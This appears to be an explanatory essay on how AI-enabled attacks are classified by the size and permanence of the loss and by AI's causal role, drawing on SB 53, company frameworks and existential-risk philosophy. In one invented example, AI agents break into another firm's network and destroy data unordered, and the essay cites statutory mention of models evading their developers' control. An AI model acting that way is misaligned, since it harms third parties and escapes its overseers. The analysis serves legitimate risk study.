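# When an AI-enabled attack is existential rather than catastrophic

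## What does it mean to sort an attack by its scale and by AI's part in it?

An AI-enabled attack is one to which an artificial intelligence (AI) system contributed, either as a tool or as the actor. Lawmakers, AI companies and researchers sort these attacks by how large and lasting the loss is and by what AI had to do with causing it. The usual words for the worst losses, "catastrophic" and "existential", come from the study of global risks, which also covers nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid impacts.

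Three invented cases show why a single label is not enough.

In the chatbot killings, a group that wants to cause mass death asks a chatbot for help with part of its planning. The members do everything else themselves, and several thousand people die.

In the runaway agents case, a company gives a routine task to AI agents, which are programs that carry out long series of actions on a computer without approval for each step. While working on the task, the agents break into another firm's network and destroy some of its data, although nobody ordered them to. The attack causes no deaths.

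In the false-alarm case, an AI system that screens sensor data for missile launches reports an attack that isn't happening. The government that relies on it launches missiles in response, its adversary fires back, and the nuclear war kills hundreds of millions of people.

Ranking these cases by number of deaths puts the false alarm first and may exclude the runaway agents, which would come first if the cases were ranked by how much the AI system did on its own. For this reason, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, treats the cause of a risk and its severity as separate dimensions.

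### The size and permanence of the loss

A catastrophic loss is a very large harm from which humanity as a whole can recover. Sources disagree widely about how large the harm must be. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of a Californian statute on the most powerful AI models, sets the minimum at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Grey and Segerie have in mind harm to roughly a tenth of the world's population.

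An existential loss is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. The exact definition is still open, and *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves) surveys four broad approaches to it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes that would qualify: extinction; irreversible collapse, in which people survive but can never rebuild a working civilisation; and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, possibly in comfort, but lose any real influence over their collective future.

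The death toll therefore does not determine whether an attack is catastrophic or existential. A large and healthy population could be permanently disempowered, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, while the survivors of an attack that killed an enormous number of people might still recover. With the same number of dead, the nuclear war in the false-alarm example would be catastrophic if the survivors rebuilt over two centuries, but existential if something prevented them from ever rebuilding.

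A risk is the possibility of a loss, but people use "existential" for both, which makes them easy to confuse. A 1% chance of extinction and the certain death of 1% of the world's population, about 80 million people, have the same expected number of deaths among people now alive. But the 1% chance is an existential risk that will most likely not end in extinction, while the 80 million deaths are a catastrophic loss that has happened. A risk is still not a loss when its estimated probability is high. Likewise, Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a low estimated chance of recovery does not show that a collapse is irreversible. The distinction also matters when losses are small. The runaway agents caused little loss, but their break-in could be good evidence of a serious risk if similar agents had access to hospitals or power grids.

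### The place of AI in the chain of causes

In an AI-assisted attack, people choose the aim and the main steps, and AI helps them. The chatbot killings are of this kind. In an AI-driven attack, an AI system itself chooses and carries out the main steps, as the runaway agents did. This implies nothing about hatred or consciousness on the machine's part. A badly specified objective, or unexpected behaviour in a new setting, is enough. (The terms vary between authors. Sienicki and Sienicki reserve "AI-enabled" for harm that people do with AI's help, and add a "sociotechnical" category for harm that arises from the way people, institutions and machines interact. They also warn that their categories overlap.)

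AI's contribution is a direct cause of harm when no other actor makes a free choice between the contribution and the harm. It is a distal cause, or distant link, when the harm occurs only after other actors have made choices of their own. The runaway agents directly caused the damage to the data. The chatbot was a distant link, because the group still had to decide to kill and then do it. Leaders also decided to fire in the false alarm, although it is arguable how free a decision can be when it rests on false information and a few minutes' thought.

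A distant contribution can still be important. The but-for test asks whether the harm would have happened without the contribution. Without the false alarm, there clearly would have been no war that day. The chatbot killings are less clear, since the group might have managed alone. Analysts handle such cases with the idea of uplift, which is how much an AI system raises an attacker's chance of success, or the harm done, over what the attacker could manage without it. Suppose the group had a 10% chance of success by itself and a 15% chance with the chatbot. The uplift is then five percentage points, whether or not the attack succeeds. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that measuring uplift requires an explicit comparison, for example between people who work with an AI system and similar people who have only conventional sources. A gain on a written test would not be enough, because someone who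 answers questions better may still fail in a laboratory.

| Case | Loss | AI's place in the chain of causes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot killings | Thousands of deaths; humanity recovers | AI-assisted attack; AI is a distant link |
| Runaway agents | Damaged data; no deaths | AI-driven attack; AI is the direct cause |
| False alarm | Hundreds of millions of deaths; recovery uncertain | People fire the weapons; AI's error is a distant link |

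AI did the most in the case with the smallest loss, and it only misread some data in the case with the largest loss. The definitions don't require a larger loss to go with a larger role for AI, and whether the two go together in practice is a factual question. Popular accounts tend to assume that they do, because they start from a combination missing from the table, in which a machine turns on its makers and destroys humanity.

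The constitution that the AI developer Anthropic wrote for its Claude models also treats scale and AI's part in a harm separately. It lists several considerations that bear on how much weight Claude should give to a potential harm, including its severity (and how reversible it is), its breadth, and whether Claude would be the proximate cause or would only have helped a human who did the harm.

### Why accidents come into it

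Strictly speaking, an attack needs someone who intends to harm a target. The false alarm begins without such a person, because a warning system malfunctioned and the government that fired first believed it was responding to an attack. War by mistake still belongs in the discussion, mainly because of its scale. Nuclear states already hold weapons that can kill hundreds of millions of people, so a small AI error in the wrong place could lead to a loss that a small group with a chatbot would find very hard to match.

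Attacks are also hard to classify when an AI system acts by itself, because the same event can be both an attack and an accident. The firm that lost its data suffered an intrusion much like one by a human hacker, but for the company that ran the agents it was a malfunction. California's legislators grouped the two together in SB 53, whose findings, in AGORA's copy, mention catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions". Grey and Segerie instead class accidents as "risk amplifiers", conditions that make every other kind of AI risk more likely and more severe.

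### Which rules apply

SB 53 puts duties on developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" covers both the size of the loss and the model's part in it. The loss must pass the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion in a single incident. The model must also contribute materially by doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading its developer's or user's control.

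The several thousand deaths in the chatbot case are many times the threshold. The case meets the rest of the definition only if the group used one of the listed weapons, which do not include ordinary firearms, and the chatbot gave expert-level help. Even then, the case is excluded if the same information was publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

The runaway agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, which is conduct the statute describes, but the loss is too small unless the damage exceeded $1 billion. The incident could still matter to the developer as a sign of what might happen next, because the definition concerns foreseeable risks of a large loss. A separate term in the statute, "critical safety incident", covers the harm that results when such a risk comes true.

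The false alarm causes by far the largest loss but fits the statute worst. A military warning system is probably not a frontier model, misreading a sensor is hard to place under any of the three kinds of conduct, and the statute excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. This is not a drafting oversight, because a transparency law for AI developers is not meant to prevent nuclear war. But it means that "catastrophic" in an AI statute cannot be used as a general measure of how bad an AI-related event was.

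### Who answers for the harm

Responsibility depends much more on AI's part in the attack than on the number of dead. In the chatbot killings, the culprits are obvious and the dispute is over the developer's share of responsibility. Anthropic compares a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. Both may have acted wrongly, but the one who broke in is more culpable. Anthropic also says that when a user lies to get help, part of the responsibility shifts to the user. These are a company's instructions for its own product, and a court need not agree with them, but they rest on an ordinary moral intuition about help and harm.

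That intuition is less helpful for the runaway agents. There is no human attacker, so those who could be responsible are the developer, the company that deployed the agents, and whoever was supposed to be watching them. In the false alarm, responsibility is hard to assign because it could fall on so many people, including the system's supplier, the officers who trusted it, and the leaders who fired. Grey and Segerie describe a similar diffusion of responsibility in what they call systemic risks, where harm emerges from AI's place in a larger system and no single actor intended it.

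The remedies differ too. A model that follows instructions perfectly would also follow a murderer's, so preventing the chatbot killings means limiting who can get which kind of help. Containment and monitoring would do more against runaway agents, and independent checks before any launch would do more against a false alarm.

### Where to count an AI-assisted pandemic

Writers have used at least four classifications for an attack in which people release an engineered pathogen that an AI system helped them prepare. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists it among the dangers from AI. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) reports it among biological dangers, while noting that the largest AI companies have raised it themselves. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) treats the convergence of the two fields, "AIxBio", as a third domain alongside biology and AI. *Current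 and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) treats AI as something that worsens other risks, including pandemics, so the pandemic itself still counts as a biological event.

All four are defensible. The trouble starts when someone adds up figures from different files. The forecasting site Metaculus offers an example. In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*, forecasters put the chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to an AI failure at 25% (468 forecasters, June 2026). A parallel question in the same Metaculus series (2018) stood at 23% for biotechnology or bioengineered organisms (220 forecasters, January 2025). The rule for combining two such figures is

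P(AI or biology) = P(AI) + P(biology) − P(both).

If no catastrophe counted under both headings, the two together would account for 48%. If every biotechnological catastrophe were also an AI failure, they would account for only 25%. The published percentages do not show where the total lies between these limits, and adding readings taken 17 months apart makes it even rougher. It is also unclear whether the AI-assisted pandemic counts as an AI failure. A chatbot that did what its user asked has not obviously failed, so a strict reader would count the pandemic under biology alone.

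People do add risks up in this way. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a forum post, lists separate Metaculus forecasts for AI, biotechnology, nuclear war and other sources, with a warning that the risks are probably not independent, because one catastrophe could worsen another. One reader added the forecasts, got about 14%, compared this with what he understood to be the overall forecast, and suggested that forecasters gave little probability to a catastrophe from an unknown source. Others replied that different people had answered each question and that more than one catastrophe could happen before 2100. Sienicki and Sienicki state formally that expected losses in separate domains add up to the total only if no loss is counted in two domains.

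The way AI catastrophes are classified can affect which work gets funded. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates the probability of an unrecoverable catastrophe related to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. The estimate is 5.7% for cases in which people lose control of the AI, and 11.7% when it also includes cases in which AI worsens another danger, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. These figures are personal judgements, not measurements, but the post relies on the difference between them to argue that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on both AI and biosecurity, should broaden its priorities beyond loss of control. Another forum post, *AI bio cannot be half of AI catastrophe risk right*, argues for quantifying the overlap between AI risk and biological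 risk, so that grantmakers and people choosing careers know how much of "AI risk" calls for work on pandemics.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates biological risks that exist without AI from those that AI enhances. Its explainer *AI and Biorisk* cautions that focusing only on AI may draw effort away from older gaps in biosecurity. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) likewise recommends studying the whole chain that leads to a biological attack, including materials, skills and laboratories, instead of testing AI models in isolation.

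There are ways to avoid double-counting a disaster that involves both AI and another cause. The rules of one small prediction market, *Which of these disasters will strike the world next?*, divide the result equally between AI and the main source of harm to people when AI sets off another disaster. An equal split is arbitrary, though, when AI's contribution was slight. A better method is to list each possible catastrophe once and record both the kind of loss and the part AI played. An AI-assisted pandemic then counts toward both the AI and biology totals, and an analyst combining them subtracts the overlap.

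## What has to be lost for an attack to be existential?

Two definitions of existential loss are in common use. The narrow one covers only human extinction, while the broad one also covers permanent losses that people survive.

### Extinction alone, or any permanent ruin

The US Congress chose the narrow definition in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which defines an existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" (govinfo, *Title 6—Domestic Security*). The Act defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back human civilisation at the global scale. It makes the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency responsible for assessing this risk. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) kept both definitions in their assessment under the Act for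 the research organisation RAND.

In govinfo's copy of the bill as introduced, global catastrophic risks include events that would "destroy" civilisation. The Act drops that word, but the change probably matters little, since whatever destroys civilisation also harms it. In both versions, the end of civilisation is not existential if some people survive it.

The broad definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is a personal, endurable loss, and a genocide is a local, terminal one. Existential risks are global and terminal. For one person, terminal outcomes include not only death but also a life sentence or severe brain damage. An existential outcome would therefore "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically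 curtail its potential". Endurable risks are those that allow recovery. Bostrom classes a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years as endurable because humanity could eventually recover from either.

Bostrom's 2013 definition, which Greaves quotes, includes the terms "premature" extinction and potential for "desirable future development". In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) shortened the definition to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He sorts these catastrophes by the kind of future people can no longer escape: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world in which civilisation continues in a terrible form.

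Suppose an attack kills most people and does so much damage that the 200 million survivors and their descendants never get beyond subsistence farming. This is a global catastrophe under the US Act, but Bostrom and Ord count it as existential. The EA Forum's reference entry *Existential catastrophe* likewise counts a collapse as existential only if it is global and irreversible.

The Act's definition can also cover outcomes that Bostrom's excludes. If humans slowly evolved into another species with lives at least as good as ours, *Homo sapiens* would eventually die out, and the Act's wording, read literally, would apply. Bostrom's definition would not, because Earth-originating intelligent life would be flourishing.

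### What each endpoint needs besides mass death

Sienicki and Sienicki explain what an argument for each of their three existential outcomes, or endpoints, has to establish.

Extinction means that no human is left alive. An attack that killed billions would not cause extinction if anyone survived. People live in scattered places, and some depend very little on power grids or trade, so anyone claiming that an attack would cause extinction has to explain what would kill the survivors too. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish lasting infertility from extinction because the last generation could live for decades and might still find a remedy.

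A collapse is irreversible only if something would prevent the survivors from ever rebuilding. The ruin of governments and factories isn't enough to show this, because societies might reorganise, even if it takes centuries. They would count as recovered if they regained the capacity for a viable civilisation, even without today's institutions or technology.

Permanent disempowerment requires people to lose both their influence and every realistic way of getting it back, but it doesn't require any deaths. Parliaments and courts might continue to meet while their decisions had no effect. People delegate all the time and keep the power to change their minds, so handing decisions to machines isn't enough by itself. To have meaningful influence, people need to be able to challenge important decisions and revise the rules under which the machines operate, but they don't need to supervise every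 automated action.

| Outcome | US Act | Bostrom and Ord |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | Existential | Existential |
| 200 million people survive but can never rebuild | Global catastrophic | Existential |
| Eight billion healthy people permanently lose control of their future | Not existential; arguably global catastrophic | Existential |
| 95% of people die, and the survivors rebuild over three centuries | Global catastrophic | Not existential |
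| Humans evolve into a flourishing new species | Existential, if read literally | Not existential |

A death toll can't measure these losses, because the chance of rebuilding also depends on whether seed stocks, engineers, libraries and working governments survive. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore describe the state of the world by biological survival, the capacity of civilisation, and human influence. Even a complete description of all three on a given day leaves out whether the damage is permanent.

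The endpoints can overlap, so adding their probabilities can count some outcomes twice, as with the forecasts for AI and biology. Suppose an analyst gives an attack a 1% chance of causing extinction, a 10% chance of causing irreversible collapse and a 10% chance of causing permanent disempowerment. The chance that it causes at least one of them is then between 10% and 21%. It is about 20% if the three are independent (1 − 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.9), but Sienicki and Sienicki warn against assuming that.

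### Numbers that stand in for extinction

Nobody would be left to confirm a complete extinction, so people who write forecasting questions use a population figure instead. Two common choices are a world population below 5,000 and a 95% fall in world population within 25 years.

A 95% fall in population is very different from a fall to 5,000 people. From today's 8.2 billion, a 95% fall would leave about 410 million people, while a fall to 5,000 would mean losing about 99.99994% of the population. Roughly 410 million people lived in the late Middle Ages, when there were large states, universities and long-distance trade. A 95% fall might still end in irreversible collapse, but its size alone gives no reason to think that it must. If the fall is measured over 25 years, part of it could also come from fewer births rather than more deaths.

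The figure of 5,000 has some support in population biology. Conservation biologists estimate a minimum viable population, the smallest population with a high chance of surviving for a stated period. In 1980 the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed an effective population of 50 to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term, and 500 to preserve enough genetic variation for later adaptation. Effective population is usually much smaller than the headcount, because some individuals have no offspring and others have many. If the effective population is between a tenth and a fifth of the headcount, Franklin's 500 corresponds to 2,500 to 5,000 individuals. *Minimum viable population size* (Traill, Bradshaw and Brook, 2007) combined published estimates for 212 species and found a median of 4,169.

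None of this gives a reliable threshold for humans. The estimates vary greatly between species, and Flather and colleagues argued against any universal number in a 2011 review. Humans, unlike wild animals, can also farm, practise medicine and keep family records to avoid inbreeding. Fewer than thirty people settled Pitcairn Island in 1790, and some of their descendants still live there. Hu and colleagues (2023) inferred from modern genomes that our ancestors once numbered about 1,280 breeding individuals for more than 100,000 years, though other geneticists dispute the result.

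On the other hand, 5,000 people might not be enough for humanity to survive. If they lived in a hundred isolated groups of fifty, a bad winter or an infection could kill one group after another. A population below 5,000 is a sign that extinction is close, but it could still recover, and a larger one could die out.

### Parfit's two wars

The best-known argument for putting the death of the last few people in a separate category comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of the world's population and one that kills everyone. Parfit believed that the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people would disagree. The Earth may remain habitable for another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years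 old. A war that kills everyone would prevent all the later history that survivors of the first war might still bring about.

Everything depends on that "might". Let D be the badness of killing everyone now alive, F the value of all later generations, and r the chance that the surviving 1% rebuild. To keep things simple, suppose that a future without rebuilding has no value. The two differences are then:

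- from peace to 99% killed: 0.99D + (1 − r)F
- from 99% killed to 100% killed: 0.01D + rF

The second is greater only when (2r − 1)F is greater than 0.98D. With a 90% chance of rebuilding, Parfit is right if later generations are worth more than about 1.2 times as much as everyone alive today. With a chance of 50% or less, he is wrong however valuable the future is, because the first war has already destroyed at least half of its expected value. His reasoning is therefore hard to reconcile with the extinction-only definition. If extinction is so terrible because the future is lost, a war whose survivors never rebuild is nearly as bad.

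Other replies reject the weight that Parfit gives to future people. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) cites the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who holds that extinction is wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because billions of future people would never exist. On her view, the second war is worse than the first mainly because it has more victims. Greaves notes other views on which early extinction might not be very bad, or bad at all. Some give far more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness, and others emphasise the harm that humans do to animals. But people who don't care about the sum of happiness can still want humanity to continue. Parfit himself mentioned the loss of future science, art and moral progress.

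Surveys give Parfit partial support. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked members of the public to make a similar comparison, but with 80% killed instead of 99%. Only about a quarter agreed with Parfit that the greater difference was between the two catastrophes. About three-quarters agreed when told that survival would lead to a very good future. The disagreement therefore seems to come more from what people expect of the future than from whether they think it matters.

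### Defining the loss by its value

Greaves starts with the simplest definition of an existential catastrophe, the extinction of the human species, and finds two faults in it. First, humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so only a premature extinction can be a catastrophe. Second, the definition should not focus on the species, because our descendants could become a new species, or leave the Earth for good lives elsewhere, without anything terrible happening. She therefore revises the definition to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

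This still omits outcomes that might be about as bad, such as a permanent world dictatorship, or climate damage that cuts the number of people the planet can ever support. Greaves therefore counts any event that is nearly as bad as extinction, or worse. If events are judged by what they actually lead to, a small good deed could count as an existential catastrophe. For example, you might help someone across the road, and the slight delay could change who is born and lead a century later to a permanent dictatorship. Greaves finds this a little strange, though perhaps not fatal to the definition.

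The alternative is to use expected value, the average value of all the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Helping someone across the road doesn't change that average in any predictable way. An event C is existential if

E(V) − E(V given C) > α × [E(V) − E(V given X)]

where V is the value of the future, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90%, and would also accept 50%. Put simply, the event must destroy most of what extinction would destroy.

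Because this definition uses expected value, it can count a catastrophe as existential even if there is a small chance of escape. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship that people have about a 1% chance of ever overthrowing. Suppose extinction is worth 0, humanity's present prospects are worth 100, life under the dictatorship is worth 5, and an overthrow would restore the full 100. The expected value after the takeover is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100, or about 6. The takeover has destroyed about 94% of the value, which exceeds either threshold. If humanity's potential instead meant the best future still possible, the dictatorship would have destroyed none of it, because an overthrow could still lead to that future.

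One problem with the definition is that it can treat revealing a disaster as causing one. Suppose the dictators secretly have AI technology that makes their rule permanent, while everyone else still hopes for a revolt. When the public learns the truth, the expected value of the future, given the public's evidence, drops sharply. With ordinary conditional probabilities, the discovery would then count as an existential catastrophe, even though the takeover did the damage. Greaves's remedy is counterfactual imaging, which revises probabilities based only on what an event would cause, not on what it would be evidence of. The discovery doesn't cause the dictatorship to be permanent, so it no longer counts.

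Another problem arises with disasters that everyone already knows about. Someone who assesses a takeover ten years later has already included it in their probabilities, so adding it again changes nothing, and the takeover doesn't seem to be a catastrophe. The natural reply is to use the probabilities from just before the takeover.

Greaves's preferred definition requires the loss to be permanent, to exclude disasters that are enormous but brief. She imagines a sadist who creates a vast number of people, tortures them all and dies, after which life returns to normal. With enough victims, the loss of expected value could equal that of extinction, even though humanity recovers completely.

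### Why permanence is a forecast

A legal threshold such as the one in SB 53 works because officials could count the dead after an attack, at least roughly. But whether the survivors ever recover depends on everything that happens afterwards, so calling an attack existential is partly a forecast unless the attack kills everyone.

Later events can refute a forecast of irreversible collapse but can hardly confirm it, because survivors who haven't rebuilt after 300 years might still do so in the next 300. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore ask for evidence of why recovery would remain impossible, and do not accept a long period of disruption as proof. Lasting damage to the soil or climate would be such evidence, as would a regime's proven ability to detect and stop every attempt at revolt.

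Under the expected-value definition, whether an attack is existential depends explicitly on a forecast of recovery. For the nuclear war that began with a false alarm, we again assume that a future without recovery is worth nothing. If the survivors have an 80% chance of recovery, the war has destroyed a fifth of the future's expected value and is not existential. If they have a 40% chance, it has destroyed three-fifths, which makes it existential if α is 50% but not if α is 90%. Two governments with different evidence could also apply the definition correctly and classify the same war differently. If existential status instead depends on what actually happens, only one government is right, but neither can know which one.

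Bostrom accepts that such judgements depend on what people know at the time. Some of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but he still counts the first test as an existential risk because people could not rule it out then. A forecast that a loss will be permanent may likewise be reasonable but turn out to be false. If people did overthrow the dictatorship in Greaves's example, she would describe this as an existential catastrophe followed by an "existential eucatastrophe", a term that Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt coined for an equally large change for the better.

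Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can forecast a disaster's long-term effects well enough to separate existential catastrophes from other global ones. They point out that economists struggle to predict national income a year ahead, and that it is still an open historical question whether a single disaster can change the whole course of humanity. The problem is especially serious for claims of irreversible collapse, because no global industrial civilisation has ever collapsed, so there is no record of how often one recovers. The distinction is still meaningful, since some damage is plainly harder to reverse than other damage. But the claim that an attack "would be existential" depends on an estimate of the chance of recovery, and readers can't assess the claim unless that estimate is stated.

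### Whose idea of a good future?

Cremer and Kemp's main objection is moral. If an existential catastrophe is a loss of value, somebody has to decide what is valuable. They argue that the field has mostly relied on one unusual outlook, which they call the techno-utopian approach. It holds that humans should develop into something better, that more happy lives make the world better, and that the distant future matters overwhelmingly. They cite estimates that the future could hold 10^58 happy simulated lives. They also cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge acts by their results. Utilitarianism, the view behind adding up happy lives in this way, belongs to that family.

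The strongest evidence for the objection is Bostrom's 2013 classification, in which any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible control over nature, is an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp imagine people who live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Under Bostrom's classification, this would be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war, and Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find that absurd.

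A vaguer word such as "potential" leaves open what has to be lost. Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then reflect at length on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to a potential that is still undefined. They would rather study the risk of extinction scientifically and leave which societies are good to a separate, openly ethical debate.

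The best reply is that a broad definition doesn't have to depend on technological maturity or the number of future lives. Greaves points out that even people who don't think extinction would be very bad are likely to regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as one of the worst possible catastrophes. She also suggests that a definition can rely less on a theory of value by describing the important cases directly. Cremer and Kemp themselves recommend a similar first step, specifying the dystopias that most moral views would reject. Restricting the category to extinction would also exclude the permanent enslavement of everyone alive, and few people of any moral outlook would want to leave that out.

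This reply works better for some endpoints than for others. Permanent disempowerment would be bad on most views, because people with different ideals all need some influence over their future to pursue them. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge, though, that deciding which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count takes a value judgement. Irreversible collapse is more open to dispute. Cremer and Kemp ask why a long future without industry should be abhorrent to someone who values virtue, freedom or equality. An attack would kill a great many people and impose that future on others who had not chosen it, but their distant descendants might not regard their own lives as a catastrophe. An analyst can account for this disagreement by reporting the chance of extinction separately from the chances of the other two endpoints.

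## How large a loss do laws, companies and researchers call catastrophic, and should there be a level above it?

The smallest loss that counts as catastrophic ranges from about 50 casualties to more than a billion deaths, depending on who uses the word. Laws have the lowest minimums, AI companies have somewhat higher ones, and researchers who study global risks use minimums far above both. Hardly any of them have a separate level for a loss from which humanity could never recover.

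### Minimums in law

Three American states now use the threshold in California's SB 53, which is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. The statute, as AGORA reproduces it, counts serious injuries as well as deaths, so "50 deaths" is only shorthand. An incident that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would be large enough.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act first used the term "critical harm", which began at 100 people killed or seriously injured, according to the law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. In March 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that brought the Act closer to California's law and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York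 State Legislature) now uses California's figures and adds that a fall in the value of equity does not count as property damage. Investors' losses in a stock-market panic after a cyberattack would therefore not count toward the $1 billion threshold.

Illinois followed with SB 315, and the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, contains the same figures. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm summary, describes the enacted thresholds as close to those in California and New York.

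SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties could easily have been different. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft gives a threshold of more than 100. The threshold determines which risks a developer has to assess and report, and doesn't mark a point at which disasters themselves change. A low threshold is easier to defend when developers' duties are mostly to publish plans and disclose incidents. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers, but not to the definition of catastrophic risk.

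The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" from general-purpose models without a casualty figure. The term covers significant effects on the EU market and foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if the harm can spread at scale. A voluntary EU Code of Practice helps companies show that they comply with the Act. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) reports that the Code considers how quickly a harm would develop and whether it would be difficult or impossible to reverse. These criteria are closer to existential loss than a casualty count is, but they don't distinguish harm to one country from harm to everyone.

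### Minimums in company policies

OpenAI has two thresholds for harm. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own policy, covers "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set this second threshold high so that the worst risks receive attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safeguards also address smaller harms. When it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, OpenAI described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

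The difference is clearest in attacks that kill nobody. The White House estimated that NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack in 2017 that did not involve AI, cost more than $10 billion worldwide. If an AI agent carried out an attack of the same size, and all the losses counted as property damage, the total would be more than ten times the states' threshold but still far below the one in OpenAI's own policy.

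Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave almost the same examples of a catastrophe as OpenAI does: thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold contains no number. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) quotes it from version 3.0 of the company's Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if its help with cyberattacks would cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", which could mean hundreds of deaths or millions.

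### Minimums in research

Researchers who study global risks use much larger figures. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković wrote that a disaster causing 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would count as a global catastrophe, while one causing 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage would not. They saw no need to draw a precise line in between. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom defined "civilisational devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than 50% in world economic output lasting more than a decade.

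Forecasters often set the threshold for a catastrophe at a loss of 10% of humanity. In the Metaculus series on global catastrophes, an event qualifies only if the world population falls by at least 10% within five years. Chin gives several million deaths as an example of a catastrophe, along with severe disruption of the global political and social order.

Grey and Segerie's 10% figure refers to people affected, not people killed. One of their examples is the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million of the world's 1.8 billion or so people, or about 3% to 6%. The pandemic would not meet Metaculus's condition, but it infected perhaps a third of humanity, so it easily meets a test of 10% affected.

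| Source | Term | Minimum harm to people | Minimum economic loss | Multiple of 50 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage | 1 |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Systemic risk | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion | 1 |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | No number | No number | – |
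| Google DeepMind, cyber threshold (version 3.0) | Severe scale | No number | No number | – |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About 40 or more |
| Anthropic, 2023 policy | Catastrophic risk | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About 40 or more |
| Chin | Catastrophic risk | Several million deaths | No number | About 60,000 or more |
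| Bostrom and Ćirković | Global catastrophe | 10 million deaths | $10 trillion | 200,000 |
| Metaculus | Global catastrophe | 10% fall in population (820 million) | No number | 16 million |
| Bostrom, 2019 | Civilisational devastation | 15% of humanity (1.2 billion) | Over half of world output for more than a decade | 25 million |
| Everyone alive | Extinction | 8.2 billion deaths | – | 164 million |

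If SB 53's minimum is 50 deaths, a tenth of today's 8.2 billion people is about 16 million times as many. "Catastrophic" therefore covers losses that differ by more than seven orders of magnitude, while the loss of all humanity is only one order of magnitude larger than the loss of a tenth. The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed almost 3,000 people, which is about 60 times the minimum in the state laws and roughly the number OpenAI calls severe. It is less than 1/3,000 of Bostrom and Ćirković's minimum for a global catastrophe.

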